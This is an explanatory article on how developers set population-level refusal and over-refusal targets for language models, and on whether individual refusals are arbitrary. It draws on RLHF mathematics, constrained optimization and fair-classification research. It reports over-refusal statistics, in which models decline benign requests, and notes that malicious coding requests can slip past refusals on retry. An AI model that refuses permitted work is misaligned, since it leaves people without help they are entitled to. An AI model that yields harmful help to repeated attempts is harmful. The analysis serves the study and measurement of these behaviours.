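# Population-level behavioral targets and arbitrariness in individual model responses

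## What are population-level targets, and when is a single response arbitrary?

A population-level target is a goal that a developer sets for a language model's behavior over a whole set of prompts rather than for any single prompt, such as "Decline 99% of requests for help with fraud." Developers use such targets because a widely used model answers far more requests than people could check one by one, and because making a model more cautious tends to make it less useful. A model that refused every request would never help a criminal, but it wouldn't help anyone else either. Developers therefore run the model on a set of test prompts, grade the responses and count how many are acceptable. A model can meet the same target in many ways, some of which leave its answer to a particular difficult request up to chance.

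The usual counts are these:

- The refusal rate is the share of a set of prompts that a model declines to answer.
- The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests to which the response gave no help with the harm. A model can earn a point here by refusing or by steering the user toward something safe.
- Over-refusal means declining a request that was in fact fine to answer. Developers report it as a share of benign prompts.
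- The win-rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's.
- Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency: claims that a model makes with 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time.

Most of the difficulty comes from borderline prompts, which are requests where reasonable judges, or the developer's own rules, don't clearly settle whether the model should help. For example, someone who asks how to open a cheap padlock without the key may have lost the key or may want to break into somebody else's shed.

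Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is a good example of how developers report these totals. A system card is the account of tests that a developer publishes with a new model. This one is dated September 1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the extra filters applied in real use. It ran the tests both through the API, which programmers use to reach the model directly, and on claude.ai, the consumer chat site, where a system prompt (standing instructions from Anthropic) precedes the user's messages.

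| Test set | Harmless response rate, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 0% | 99.98% | 0.17% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 0% | 100% | 0.45% |
| Disordered eating | 95.69% | 0% | 99.43% | 0% |
| Elections | 99.67% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The breakdown by policy area gives developers findings they can act on. Through the API, disordered eating scores four points below child safety. Fable 5.1 scored below the older Claude Opus 5, which reached 96.34% in the same setting, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal substances. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slight drop from Opus 5, with the same main cause. Each policy area's score, however, is still a total, taken over a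 smaller set.

A person who sends Fable 5.1 one question about drug use and gets a refusal can't learn from the table whether the model would have answered the same question a minute later, or why it refused. The margins Anthropic prints beside its rates (± 0.73 points on the 94.67%) apply to the average, not to any one prompt. The question may not resemble anything in the test sets behind these rates, since the harmless response rate covers requests that are harmful or clearly break the rules, and the over-refusal rate covers requests that are fine to answer. Anthropic also tests ambiguous prompts but includes them in neither rate.

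OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same week in September, reports comparable totals using a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI built the main test set around conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts, up from 94.3% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and to 97.0% of "dual-use" ones, which have both legitimate and dangerous applications, up from 91.1%. Over-refusal on benign biology prompts doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%, although OpenAI reports improvements in both safety and over-refusal across its tests as a whole. The outside group SecureBio found a similar tradeoff when it tested the model together with its safeguards. They stopped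 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should stop, up from 66.2%, but let through 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%.

That leaves about one in twenty benign biology requests blocked. A biologist whose request was blocked would want to know whether one kind of request in twenty is always blocked, or whether any request has a one-in-twenty chance of being blocked.

### How a refusal comes about

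A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has written so far. Software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only possible first tokens are "Sorry" and "Sure", and "Sorry" scores one point higher. The draw yields "Sorry" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Many current models, including Fable 5.1, also write out reasoning before they reply, and the random draws in that reasoning can affect whether they refuse. For each prompt, the probability that a model refuses is the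 sum of the probabilities of all the complete responses that amount to a refusal.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, shifts these probabilities. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. The language model then responds to many prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the model's starting behavior. In the standard mathematical form, ideal training multiplies the ratio of any two responses' starting probabilities by exp(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards. If a refusal and a helpful answer start out equally likely and the refusal earns a reward 3β higher, the model ends up choosing the refusal about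 95% of the time when it gives one of those two responses. If they earn the same reward, they stay equally likely. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it still produces a set of probabilities, and it pushes them close to 0 or 1 when the rewards differ clearly but not when they are nearly tied.

### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call a model's refusal arbitrary may have quite different complaints in mind. The padlock question can serve for all of them.

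The simplest complaint is that the decision changes between samples. A user might get a refusal, then send exactly the same words in a new conversation and get instructions, with only the random draw differing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of fairly small models, found an average flip rate (the share of prompts that drew both decisions) of 19.4% at temperature 1.

A decision can also change between training runs. A training run is one execution of a training recipe, and its seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the examples. Suppose the released model refuses the padlock question every time, but the same model trained with another seed would answer it every time. The user would see no inconsistency, yet the refusal would be due to the seed. Researchers on fair classification use the term "predictive multiplicity" for the general situation in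 which equally good models give conflicting decisions on the same case.

A response can also be called arbitrary when it depends on wording alone. For example, a model might answer "How do I open a padlock without its key?" but refuse "How do you get a padlock open if you don't have the key?" Each decision may be repeatable, but the two questions ask for the same thing, so the difference in wording is no reason to treat them differently. A small change in wording does sometimes change the request, as when "without its key" becomes "without the owner noticing."

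In the last sense, a response can be arbitrary even if it never changes. A model might refuse the padlock question in every sample, after every training run and in every wording, yet just as reliably explain how to open a bicycle lock. If nobody can point to a difference between the two requests that would justify treating them differently, the refusal is arbitrary. It will have a cause, perhaps a quirk in the examples that people graded, but a cause is not the same as a reason. A reason is a consideration that bears on whether to help, and it must also apply to similar cases.

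An example of a decision that does have one comes from the election tests in the Fable 5.1 card. Asked to write a scene for a novel about a deceptive phone call concerning polling places, the model wrote the scene and left out the script of the call. It explained that the script would work just as well outside the novel. One may disagree with that, but it is a consideration of the right type, and it applies equally to a phishing email in a thriller. (It is a separate matter whether the explanation a model gives matches the process that led to its decision.)

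By the same test, some kinds of variation are not arbitrary. Fable 5.1 is more guarded on claude.ai than through the API because Anthropic's instructions on the site require it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra so that OpenAI can make its refusals stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore send the same words and get different answers by design. The policy may be bad or the flag mistaken, but the difference is not due to chance.

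### Three models with one refusal rate

Models with the same refusal rate can differ in ways the rate doesn't show. The following example treats every response as either a refusal or an answer. This is a simplification, since through the API, Fable 5.1 sometimes declined an explicit request about drugs but then gave related practical detail, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged. Suppose there are three models, each with a recipe that its developer could rerun with a new seed. All three refuse 30% of the same large set of borderline prompts.

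The Coin model has a 30% chance of refusing any given prompt, regardless of which training run produced it. The Lottery model either always refuses a given prompt or always answers it. It refuses 30% of prompts, but which ones varies randomly between training runs, and every prompt is equally likely to be among them. The List model is also consistent on each prompt, but it refuses the same 30% in every run.

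Score a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0. The average score is 0.3, and the variance, which measures how much individual scores scatter around that average, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three models. What differs is where the scatter comes from. Write p for the chance that a particular run refuses a particular prompt, q for the average of p over all runs for that prompt, and m for the average over everything, here 0.3. Then

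m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + average of (p − q)² + average of (q − m)²

The average of p(1 − p) is the within-prompt part: the scatter that remains when one run answers one prompt again and again. The average of (p − q)² is the between-run part, the disagreement among runs about the same prompt. The average of (q − m)² is the between-prompt part, and it reflects the fact that the recipe treats some prompts differently from others. The equation holds for any model, since the squared terms cancel on averaging and leave m − m². For the three models it gives:

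| Model | Within-prompt | Between-run | Between-prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Lottery | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| List | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The within-prompt and between-run parts count as randomness because neither the request nor the recipe determines the outcome. The between-prompt part doesn't count, because any policy that refuses some requests and answers others would produce it. By this measure, the Coin and Lottery models are entirely random on these prompts, and the List model is not random at all.

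Real models will fall in between. If a model refuses half of its borderline prompts 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, in every run, its overall refusal rate is again 30%. The within-prompt variance is 0.17 and the between-prompt variance is 0.04, so about four fifths of the total variance is due to chance.

The usual test, with one response per prompt, gives 30% for all three models, so it can't tell them apart. Asking twice identifies the Coin model, whose two responses differ on 42% of prompts (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). After ten responses per prompt, about 97% of its prompts have produced both decisions. The Lottery and List models always repeat their decision on a given prompt, so telling those two apart requires retraining. Two Lottery runs will disagree on 42% of prompts, while two List runs will disagree on none. Within any single run, the Lottery model's entire variance of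 0.21 appears as between-prompt variance, as it would if the model had a policy. Anthropic followed the usual practice of running its harmlessness tests on the final snapshot of Fable 5.1, but testing one snapshot can't show what another seed would have done, however many questions are asked.

The decomposition misses some kinds of arbitrariness. Suppose the List model refuses 30% of the phrasings of every question. All its variance is still between prompts, even though its decisions depend arbitrarily on wording. To catch this, a tester has to group the prompts by meaning and split the between-prompt variance into variance within groups and variance between them. No variance calculation can detect whether there is a good reason for refusing some prompts and not others. A List model that refuses the most dangerous 30% of requests has the same row in the table as one that refuses 30% chosen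 by letter count.

Some published measures do depend on the within-prompt part. In one of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI gives an automated attacker a budget of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists every one. A model with an independent 99% chance of resisting each attempt would resist all of a hundred attempts only 37% of the time, while a model that always refused would resist them all. OpenAI's attacker learns from each answer, so its attempts are not independent, and the result depends on both chance and the attacker's skill. Still, a small chance of failing on each attempt lowers this score much more than it would lower an average.

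More often, testers pool the parts. To test misuse of Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a set of 61 malicious requests, ran each one ten times, and reported a refusal rate of 90.3%, or 551 refusals and 59 lapses in 610 trials. Those lapses may have come from 59 requests that each got through once. In that case, nearly all the variance is within-prompt, and almost any of these requests will succeed for someone willing to retry. Or five requests may have gotten through every time and a sixth nine times out of ten, while the other 55 never did. In that case, the model has a few fixed gaps that a developer could find and close. Ten runs per request are enough to tell these two cases apart, but only if the tester keeps the counts for each request separate.

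## How much does a target for the whole leave open about each prompt?

A population-level target can settle the decision on a single prompt or leave it completely open, depending on how the developer writes the target. A required refusal rate restricts individual decisions very little. A target that adds up a separate score for each prompt settles every decision except ties. A limit on total harm makes the best decision on one prompt depend on which other prompts are in the set.

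### A bare rate

Suppose a developer's only requirement is that a model refuse 300 out of 1,000 borderline prompts. There are 1000!/(300! × 700!) ways to pick the 300, which is more than 10²⁶³. Refusing the 300 most dangerous prompts meets the target, and so does refusing the 300 least dangerous. This count assumes the model makes the same decision each time it sees a given prompt. If it may refuse a prompt only some of the time, the target requires only that the 1,000 refusal probabilities average 0.3, which is one equation with 1,000 unknowns.

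Two models that meet the target may still disagree on many prompts. If each refuses 300 prompts at random, like two runs of the Lottery model, they disagree on about 42% of prompts. If they never refuse the same prompt, they disagree on 60%.

Setting a separate refusal rate for each subject still leaves much open about individual prompts. If the developer sorts the prompts into ten policy areas of 100 and requires 30% refusals in each, there are more than 10²⁵⁴ ways to choose which prompts to refuse. Two models that choose at random within each area disagree on 42% of prompts on average.

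A target constrains individual decisions much more when the prompts are labeled harmful or benign. Suppose that 500 of the prompts are clearly harmful and 500 clearly benign, and the developer requires the model to refuse at least 99% of the harmful ones and at most 1% of the benign ones. Each model can then make at most ten mistakes, so two models can disagree on at most 20 of the 1,000 prompts. Rates like those in Anthropic's system cards therefore determine most decisions in clear cases. But borderline prompts have no agreed label, so the developer can't set a limit on the error rate for them.

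The counting argument shows that a refusal rate can't guarantee anything about a particular borderline prompt. It doesn't show that real models choose at random, because developers train them on scores for individual responses rather than on a rate alone.

### A sum of separate scores

A target is separable if it is a sum or average of scores that each depend on only one prompt and the response to it. The model's response to one prompt then doesn't affect the scores available on any other, so the total is highest when each prompt gets the response that scores highest for it.

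Suppose answering the padlock question scores 0.6 and refusing scores 0.5. A model that refuses with probability p scores 0.6 − 0.1p on average, which is highest when p is zero. Any randomness lowers the total, whatever the other 999 prompts are. Every value of p gives the same average only if the two scores are equal. This is the main reason a population-level target need not produce randomness.

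For example, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a safety grade by a helpfulness grade, each between 0 and 1. Suppose step-by-step instructions for the padlock get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, a general explanation of how cheap locks fail gets 0.6 and 1, and a refusal that suggests a locksmith gets 0.5 and 1. The products are 0.54, 0.6 and 0.5, so the general explanation gets the highest reward.

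A reward of this kind can also reduce arbitrary differences between wordings. OpenAI trained its earlier model o3 to judge whether to refuse a request. The model gave one prompt full details of a circuit for igniting fireworks material, but refused another that asked for the same details in more suspicious-sounding words. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that focused on the user's apparent intent. Grading the safety of the response's content gives a model less reason to treat the two prompts differently, although OpenAI's policy still requires a refusal when a user states a clear intent to do harm.

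The same logic appears in the older problem of a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) that may decline to decide. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, first consider the case where declining incurs a fixed loss. The best classifier declines whenever its expected loss from deciding is greater than that loss. Both choices are optimal only when the two losses are equal, and there is always a best strategy without randomness.

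In practice, a target leaves near-ties almost as open as ties, because no developer reaches the exact maximum. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 prompts are clear, where a wrong decision loses a full point, and 200 are borderline, where the worse decision loses only 0.01. A model that makes the worse decision on all 200 borderline prompts loses two points, the same as a model that gets two clear cases wrong. Its average score falls by 0.002. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.2 percentage points, well inside the ±0.73 percentage points that Anthropic reported alongside its harmless response rate for Fable 5.1. There are 2²⁰⁰ ways to decide the 200 borderline prompts, or more than 10⁶⁰, and a test with that margin of error could not distinguish any of them from the best.

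An average also doesn't show which prompts an improvement came from. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about mathematics and coding tasks, where raising the chance of success from near zero to 0.1 on a hard task adds as much reward as raising it from 0.9 to 1 on an easy one. Likewise, if answering is better than refusing by the same margin on every prompt, a model gains as much by cutting refusals from 60% to 50% on ten prompts as by going from always refusing to always answering on one.

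### A limit on total harm

Developers often want a model to be as helpful as possible without causing more than a certain amount of harm. Let b be the benefit of answering a given prompt, h the expected harm, and a the probability that the model answers. Refusing has no benefit and no harm. The problem is to make the sum of a × b over all prompts as large as possible while keeping the sum of a × h within a budget H. This target is not separable, because harm from one answer leaves less of the budget for the others. (Fairness rules that equalize error rates between groups link cases together in a similar way.)

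The standard solution is to put a price, λ, on each unit of harm. Answering a prompt is then worth b − λh, which depends on that prompt alone. The model should answer if the benefit exceeds λ times the harm and refuse if it falls short, and it may do either if they are equal. The developer sets λ, and the share of answers at equality, so that the harm comes to exactly H. (If answering everything stays within the budget, λ is zero.)

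No other plan within the budget does better. Let B* be the total benefit under this rule, and let B and K be the total benefit and harm under any other plan within the budget. The rule maximizes total benefit minus λ times total harm, so B − λK is at most B* − λH. Hence B is at most B* − λ(H − K). Since K is no larger than H, B can't exceed B*.

The following example has five prompts and a harm budget of 6.5:

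| Prompt | Benefit | Harm | Benefit per unit of harm | Answered, all five prompts | Answered, without prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 100% | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 12.5% |

With all five prompts, answering the first three uses 5 units of harm and leaves 1.5, which is half of what answering prompt 4 would use. The best plan is therefore to answer prompt 4 half the time, for a total benefit of 16.5. Here λ is 1. Without randomness, the best a model can do is answer only prompts 1 to 3, for a benefit of 15.

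If nobody sends prompt 2 and the budget stays the same, λ falls to 0.5. The model then answers prompt 4 every time instead of half the time, and even answers prompt 5 one time in eight. Prompt 4 hasn't changed, so how reliably its sender gets an answer depends on whether somebody else sent prompt 2.

Developers are more likely to use an average constraint, which limits the mean harm over all prompts. Under this constraint, more harmless traffic can make the best policy more permissive toward dangerous requests. The budget of 6.5 for five prompts is an average of 1.3. Suppose two more people ask for soup recipes, which are useful and do no harm. The same average allows a total of 9.1 for seven prompts, so the best policy now always answers prompt 4 and answers prompt 5, the most harmful, 27.5% of the time.

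Mathematicians have long known that limits like this can require randomness. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes, models of repeated choices under uncertainty with a limit on some expected cost. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses Altman's theorems to show that at least one optimal policy makes no more randomizations than there are constraints. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states the result in terms of states, the situations in which a choice arises. With L constraints, the best policy is random in up to L states. If each prompt is a state, one limit on total harm requires a random choice on at most one prompt. A separate limit for each of the 16 policy areas that Anthropic tests would require random choices on at most 16, which is very few in a set of thousands. The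 dependence on the rest of the set matters more, because it affects every prompt whose ratio of benefit to harm is close to λ.

The coin is also unnecessary when many cases are equally good candidates. Franc and colleagues show this for a classifier that must decide at least a given share of its cases with as few errors as possible. Suppose it must decide 70 cases out of 100, and its risk of error is 5% on 60 of them, 10% on another 20 and 30% on the last 20. It should decide the 60 safest cases and any ten of the 20 with a 10% risk, which can be chosen in 184,756 ways. Choosing them by coin, training seed or alphabetical order would meet the target equally well. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) also gives a randomized rule that is optimal for any distribution of cases. If no two cases have the same risk and each is a tiny part of the whole, a threshold on risk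 is enough without randomness, but the threshold still depends on the whole population.

In practice, developers have to estimate λ. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate it for two small language models, using the same average constraint as Safe RLHF, an earlier training method. They generate several responses to each prompt in a small calibration set, grade them for helpfulness and harm, and search for the λ at which average harm just meets the limit. For the Llama model, this λ was 0.6. Average harm exceeded the limit at lower values, and higher values reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

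They warn that the result may change if the calibration prompts don't match real use. As a precaution, they suggest resampling the calibration set many times and using a value near the top of the resulting range. The decision on a prompt near the threshold can therefore depend on which prompts happened to be in the calibration set.

A limit on each response avoids all this. If no response may do more than 2 units of harm, the model answers prompts 1 to 3 and refuses prompts 4 and 5, whatever else is in the set. This loses 1.5 units of benefit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the same tradeoff in general terms: limits that must hold with certainty usually give more safety and less reward than limits on expected harm.

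A limit on the expected harm for each prompt still lets a model vary its response to the same prompt. With a limit of 2, a model could answer prompt 4 two thirds of the time and prompt 5 half the time. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) explains that mixing actions doesn't help a model meet the stricter kind of limit, which applies at every step, because any action the model might take, however rarely, must satisfy that limit by itself.

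### The penalty for leaving the starting model

RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model changes the result for separable targets. Consider one prompt with two possible responses, a refusal and an answer. Let p₀ be the starting probability of refusal, p the probability after training, and m the margin, meaning the reward for refusing minus the reward for answering. Apart from a constant, training maximizes

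p × m − β × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(m/β)

So training multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(m/β), the same rule as for any two responses. With β = 0.1, the formula gives these refusal probabilities:

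| Margin in favor of refusal | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 52.5% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 73% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 99.96% | 99.995% | 99.9995% |

The target is still separable. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, write it as an average over prompts and prove that it has exactly one best solution, but that solution is a set of probabilities for each prompt. Without the penalty, a margin of 0.1 would be enough to make refusal the only best response. With the penalty, a model that initially answers 50% of the time should ideally still answer 27% of the time, and two attempts at the same prompt will produce different decisions 39% of the time. If two training runs had the same starting model and reward model and both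 reached the ideal, they would agree on all these probabilities, and the only randomness left would come from sampling a response to each prompt.

How far training shifts the odds between two responses depends only on the ratio of the reward margin to β. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes a margin of 0.1 shift the odds as much as a margin of 1 did before. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) observe in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at a β of 0.001 a model in effect has a single solution left. But when two responses earn equal rewards, no value of β changes their relative probabilities. If the starting model refused 10% of the time, largely because of its original training text, the trained model will also refuse 10% of the time.

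A penalty on harm fits into the same formula. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the best policy under a constraint on average harm uses helpfulness minus λ times harm as the reward. Suppose that answering the padlock question is 0.3 more helpful than refusing and does 0.5 more harm. At λ = 0.6 the two responses tie, and a model that starts at 50% stays there. At λ = 0.8 refusing scores 0.1 higher, and the model refuses 73% of the time. So if a change in the calibration prompts moved λ from 0.6 to 0.8, the model would refuse the padlock question more often, even if none of those prompts were about locks.

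Real models can refuse or answer a prompt in many ways, and the best responses of each kind affect the refusal rate more than the average ones do. Suppose the starting model refuses half the time and β = 0.1. Every refusal gets a reward of 0.5, while nine tenths of the answers get 0.4 and one tenth get 0.8. The average answer gets 0.44, less than a refusal. But exp(r/β), where r is the reward, is so much larger for the good answers that the ideal model refuses only 30% of the time. Whether a model refuses a borderline prompt can therefore depend on whether its starting version sometimes produced a very good answer.

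Matrenok and colleagues note that several recent methods for training models to reason leave out the penalty to allow larger changes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, all the probability should go to the highest-scoring response. If several responses tie for the highest score, they should share all the probability, but the target doesn't specify how.

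The course of training determines how probability is split between equally good responses. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a simplified model in which training raises each response's score at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage over the average response. Of two equally good responses, the likelier one gains faster, and its lead may have come only from random initialization or sampling noise. Suppose a refusal starts at 35%, an equally rewarded answer at 30%, and a useless reply at 35%. According to their equation, by the time training has reduced the useless reply to 1%, the refusal is at about 63% and the answer at 36%, and the gap is still growing. In a rerun where the answer started slightly ahead, the answer's lead would grow instead. The KL penalty counteracts this drift by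 pulling both runs toward the same probabilities.

### Weak signals

A target produces arbitrary decisions when it constrains only a total, when a prompt's scores are tied, or when the margin between them is small compared with β. Borderline prompts are especially likely to have small margins, because the rewards come from people's judgments and people disagree about these prompts.

Developers usually fit reward models so that the difference in reward between two responses equals the log odds that a judge prefers one to the other. If 55% of judges prefer a refusal, the difference is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, a model that initially refuses half the time ends up refusing 88% of the time. If 65% of judges prefer a refusal, it ends up refusing 99.8% of the time. With the same β and starting rate, the model gives each response more than 1% of the time only when judges split more evenly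 than about 61 to 39. Judges split less evenly than that on many requests that people would call borderline, so an ideally trained model would treat those requests quite consistently.

Inside the band, the result depends on which judges the developer happened to ask. Suppose the population is evenly divided on the padlock question and the developer collects 100 judgments. The share that favors refusal will typically miss 50% by about five points. If the share is 55%, the model refuses 88% of the time, and if it is 45%, the model refuses 12% of the time. With β at 0.02, these figures become 99.996% and 0.004%, so two models whose developers sampled different judges could give opposite answers, each with almost perfect consistency. Real reward models pool judgments from many similar prompts, which reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

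## What does research on fair classification show about equal scores and conflicting decisions?

Statisticians knew well before language models that equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about the same case. Researchers on fair classification have since measured how often this happens in programs that make predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime. These classifiers are small enough to retrain dozens or hundreds of times, so researchers can see directly how much individual predictions vary by chance even when the overall score is good.

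### From Rashomon to ambiguity

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual tests of fit, yet they lead to different conclusions about how the inputs affect the outcome. Breiman, who worried about what this meant for explanation, named the problem after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that if many different models are equally good, a statistician can't tell which of them generated the data.

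In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied conflicting decisions rather than conflicting explanations. They called these conflicts predictive multiplicity and proposed ways to measure them. Let R(h) be the share of cases that a classifier h gets wrong, let h₀ be the most accurate classifier of its type, and let ε be a small tolerance, such as one percentage point.

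- The Rashomon set contains every classifier of that type with R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε.
- Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one member of the Rashomon set disagrees with h₀. Since h₀ is itself a member, this equals the share on which at least two members disagree.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single member disagrees with h₀.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) added a measure for individual cases called self-consistency. It is the probability that two models trained by the same procedure on different samples of the data agree on a case. If a share q of such models predicts yes, self-consistency is 1 − 2q(1 − q), which is 1 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. To estimate it, Cooper and colleagues train B models, count the B₁ that predict yes and the B₀ that predict no, and compute 1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B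 − 1)).

Ambiguity and self-consistency can give very different impressions of the same models. Ambiguity counts a case in full even if only one model in a thousand gives a different decision, so adding models to the comparison can raise it but never lower it. The Lottery model, which refuses a new random 30% of prompts in each training run, has a self-consistency of 0.58 on every prompt, however many runs there are. Its ambiguity is 42% after two runs and about 97% after ten.

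Marx and colleagues give a small example of maximum ambiguity. It has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, 25 for each combination of features. The correct label is positive when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, can't get all four combinations right. Four linear classifiers tie for the best accuracy, 75%, and each is wrong on a different combination. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and every one of the 100 cases gets conflicting predictions from at least one pair.

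Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. When there are only two labels, two classifiers disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy is at most 2R(h₀) + ε. The four classifiers in the example reach this limit. The same reasoning gave the earlier limit of 20 disagreements for two models that each make at most ten mistakes.

Marx and colleagues then measured multiplicity in real data. One dataset covered 5,380 people from the COMPAS data, which the news organization ProPublica had used to examine software that predicts reoffending. The best linear classifier got 32.7% of the training cases wrong. For 44% of people, the researchers found another linear classifier that reversed the person's prediction and had an error rate within one percentage point of the best. This share is the ambiguity. A single classifier within that margin reversed the predictions for 17%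 of people. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

These figures depended on an exhaustive search. When the researchers instead fitted 1,100 linear classifiers with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7% in the main COMPAS dataset. A sample of models can't rule out conflicts beyond those it reveals. Marx and colleagues also tried to break ties by preferring models with similar accuracy across racial groups, but 102 models were still within 1% of the best on that criterion too.

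An exhaustive search, however, may find conflicting models that no developer would train in practice. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement under ordinary training, using 101 random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) trained on resampled versions of the COMPAS data. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 18% of the models classified them differently from the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models were split almost evenly. The average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Results on Old Adult, an older census dataset used to predict income, were much more stable, with a self-consistency above 0.9 for most people.

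Chance variation can also make a model look unfair. Cooper and colleagues found that each group's error rate differed radically between individual models trained on the same task. Once they combined many models and left out the least consistent cases, error rates were nearly equal across groups on most of the standard benchmarks, without any fairness correction. A total measured on one trained model may therefore reflect that training run more than the training method. The same could be true of a refusal rate for a single policy area if the developer measures it on one final snapshot.

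### Why a fairness target can increase disagreement

Group fairness rules are also population-level targets, because they restrict error rates or approval rates in each group without specifying the decision for any individual. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that meeting such a target does not necessarily make individual decisions less arbitrary and can make them more arbitrary.

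They began with a rule called overall accuracy equality, which requires a model to be equally accurate in every group. They proved that, for any dataset and any error rate ε up to 50%, there is a set of m models that satisfy this rule perfectly and have an ambiguity of min(100%, mε). (Here ε is a model's whole error rate, not its distance from the best model.)

The proof works by constructing the models. Suppose ε is 5% and each group of people is split into 20 equal parts. The first model is wrong about the first part of every group and right about everyone else, the second is wrong about the second part, and so on. Every model is 95% accurate in every group, but each person gets a wrong decision from one of the 20 models, so ambiguity is 20 × 5% = 100%.

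However, any two of the 20 models disagree on only 10% of people, and 19 of the 20 give any particular person the correct decision. The proof also allows any classifier, including ones that no training procedure would produce. It shows that equal accuracy across groups can't guarantee low ambiguity as long as models make some errors, but it doesn't show how much ambiguity to expect in practice.

A fairness rule can increase disagreement between models even though it eliminates some of them, as a simple example from Long and colleagues shows. A classifier receives one number for each person and outputs yes if the number is above a threshold. Without a fairness rule, the best threshold is 0, which produces fewer errors than any other threshold. The fairness measure, Mean EO, is the average of two gaps between groups, one in how often the classifier outputs yes when yes is correct and the other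 in how often it outputs yes when no is correct. At a threshold of 0, Mean EO is 0.15.

Now suppose Mean EO may not exceed 0.1, which excludes the threshold of 0. Of the remaining thresholds, two tie for the fewest errors, one on each side of 0. They are equally accurate and equally fair, but anyone whose number falls between them gets a yes under one and a no under the other.

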